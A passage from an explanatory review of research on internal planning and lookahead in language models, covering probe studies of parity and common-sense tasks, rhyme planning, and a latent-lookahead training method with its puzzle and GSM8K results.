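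The probe's result after the second-to-last digit is more informative. Only one digit remained, and it had been in the prompt all along, yet the probe still couldn't decode the outcome. The models seem to have carried out each step of the count only when they wrote it.

The parity result therefore shows a limit on foresight about results, but it provides little evidence about whether a model plans which approach to take. A mathematician can choose to prove a theorem by induction without yet knowing whether the proof will work. Similarly, a model could settle on a method before its first written step. Parity offers hardly any choice of method, and Xu and colleagues didn't train a probe to predict the method.

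Researchers could test this with problems that have two standard methods of solution. They would train a probe to predict which method the model will attempt from its internal state before the trace begins, then steer that state and see whether the method changes. A positive result would show foresight only if the model selected the method based on a prediction of where each one would lead.

A probe can also fail when the model has the answer, because the answer might be spread over several positions or stored in a form that the adapter can't read. These probing experiments didn't change the internal states, so they don't show whether the models used the early impressions that the probe could read.

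Xu and colleagues used those internal signals in software that ran outside the model. The software let the model write five tokens of reasoning, then switched reasoning off and had it answer directly if the probe's confidence in the answer was high. With Qwen3-32B, it switched reasoning off for 16.2% of questions in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and for none of the parity problems. Across all tasks, it did so for 2.8% of questions, and average accuracy fell by 0.03 points.

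The probe therefore distinguished between tasks sensibly, but the main results don't compare it with skipping the trace on randomly chosen questions within each task. Random skipping might also have reduced accuracy only slightly on common-sense questions. Software outside the model determined whether to skip the trace, as with the probes that detect when a model has committed to an answer.

### What internal planning implies for self-managed loops

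Rhyme planning doesn't require a self-managed loop. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned for "rabbit" while writing a line of verse straight through, with no reasoning trace and no decision about whether to check or stop. More findings like this would show that language models can look ahead, but not that managing their own reasoning helps them do it. They could support a rival explanation, that a model solves problems better because its layers plan well, regardless of how it divides its effort.

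Internal planning would also weaken the case that the four-in-a-row players were short-sighted, because a model may still make the same predictions internally after researchers delete the written ones.

To connect internal planning with a self-managed loop, researchers would have to show that the model's representation of a future outcome affects its decisions about its reasoning. For example, they might find an internal signal that the current approach will fail, strengthen that signal, and see whether the model abandons the approach sooner. None of the rhyme studies tests anything like this.

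Rhyming is also an easy case when judged by the conditions for foresight in games, because the model only has to steer its own text towards a suitable word, without predicting how an opponent or a search engine will respond.

### Training a model to look ahead internally

Developers can also train internal lookahead directly. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called latent lookahead. At a chosen point, the model stops writing and, for a set number of steps, feeds its latest internal state back in as if it were the next token. Training pushes the first of these states to predict the next token of the correct answer, the second to predict the token after that, and so on. Each state can also use information from the others, so a prediction about a later token can correct an earlier one. After these steps, the model writes its next token.

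Sudoku shows why this might help. The first empty cell in a row may seem to allow either 1 or 3, but if a later cell in that row can only be 3, the first must be 1. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to fill the first cell before the later one, so it benefits from working out both before writing either.

Noci and colleagues trained very small, two-layer transformers on four kinds of puzzle. They compared their method with ordinary training and with pause tokens, which are filler that gives the model the same number of extra positions. In ProsQA, the model must find which of two points a starting point connects to.

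| Training method | 4×4 Sudoku | 9×9 Sudoku | ProsQA | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 12.5% | 80.5% | 18.5% |
| Pause tokens | 86.0% | 12.5% | 82.5% | 19.5% |
| Latent lookahead | 93.5% | 35.5% | 91.8% | 21.5% |

The gain on 9×9 Sudoku is far too large to be due to chance, but the 3-point gain on mazes could easily be, since it amounts to only 6 of the 200 test mazes.

Latent lookahead uses more serial computation than pause tokens, however, because it sends each state through the layers again, whereas pause tokens, like other filler, add no serial steps. Noci and colleagues therefore also compared 15 passes through their two-layer model with one pass through an ordinary 32-layer model, which takes about as much computation. On 4×4 Sudoku, latent lookahead solved 89% of puzzles and the deep model 80%. But the deep model had about 15 times as many parameters and only 1,800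 puzzles to learn from, which may have held it back.

A better control used the same repeated passes but trained only the last internal state to predict a token. It also beat ordinary training, so some of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. Noci and colleagues attribute the rest to training the intermediate states on future tokens. Training on future tokens was not enough by itself either. A model that learned to predict several tokens ahead, but did no extra computation when answering, stopped improving as it was trained to predict more tokens.

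In another variant, each internal state could read only the states before it, so later predictions could no longer correct earlier ones. This variant did worse, which supports the idea that the model uses its predictions to improve its choice of the next token, although the variant was also trained differently.

Latent lookahead is not a self-managed loop, because the model doesn't decide when to look ahead or for how many steps. In the main experiments, it always looked ahead once, right after the question. The benefit largely disappeared when Noci and colleagues added the method to existing language models. With OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, accuracy on GSM8K was 38.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 39.0% with four steps of lookahead and 37.9% with six. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved from 46.3% to at most 47.0% on the same test and did no better on Sudoku. Each result comes from a single training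 run. Noci and colleagues suggest that these models may already have learned to look ahead during their original training, which would leave less for the method to add.
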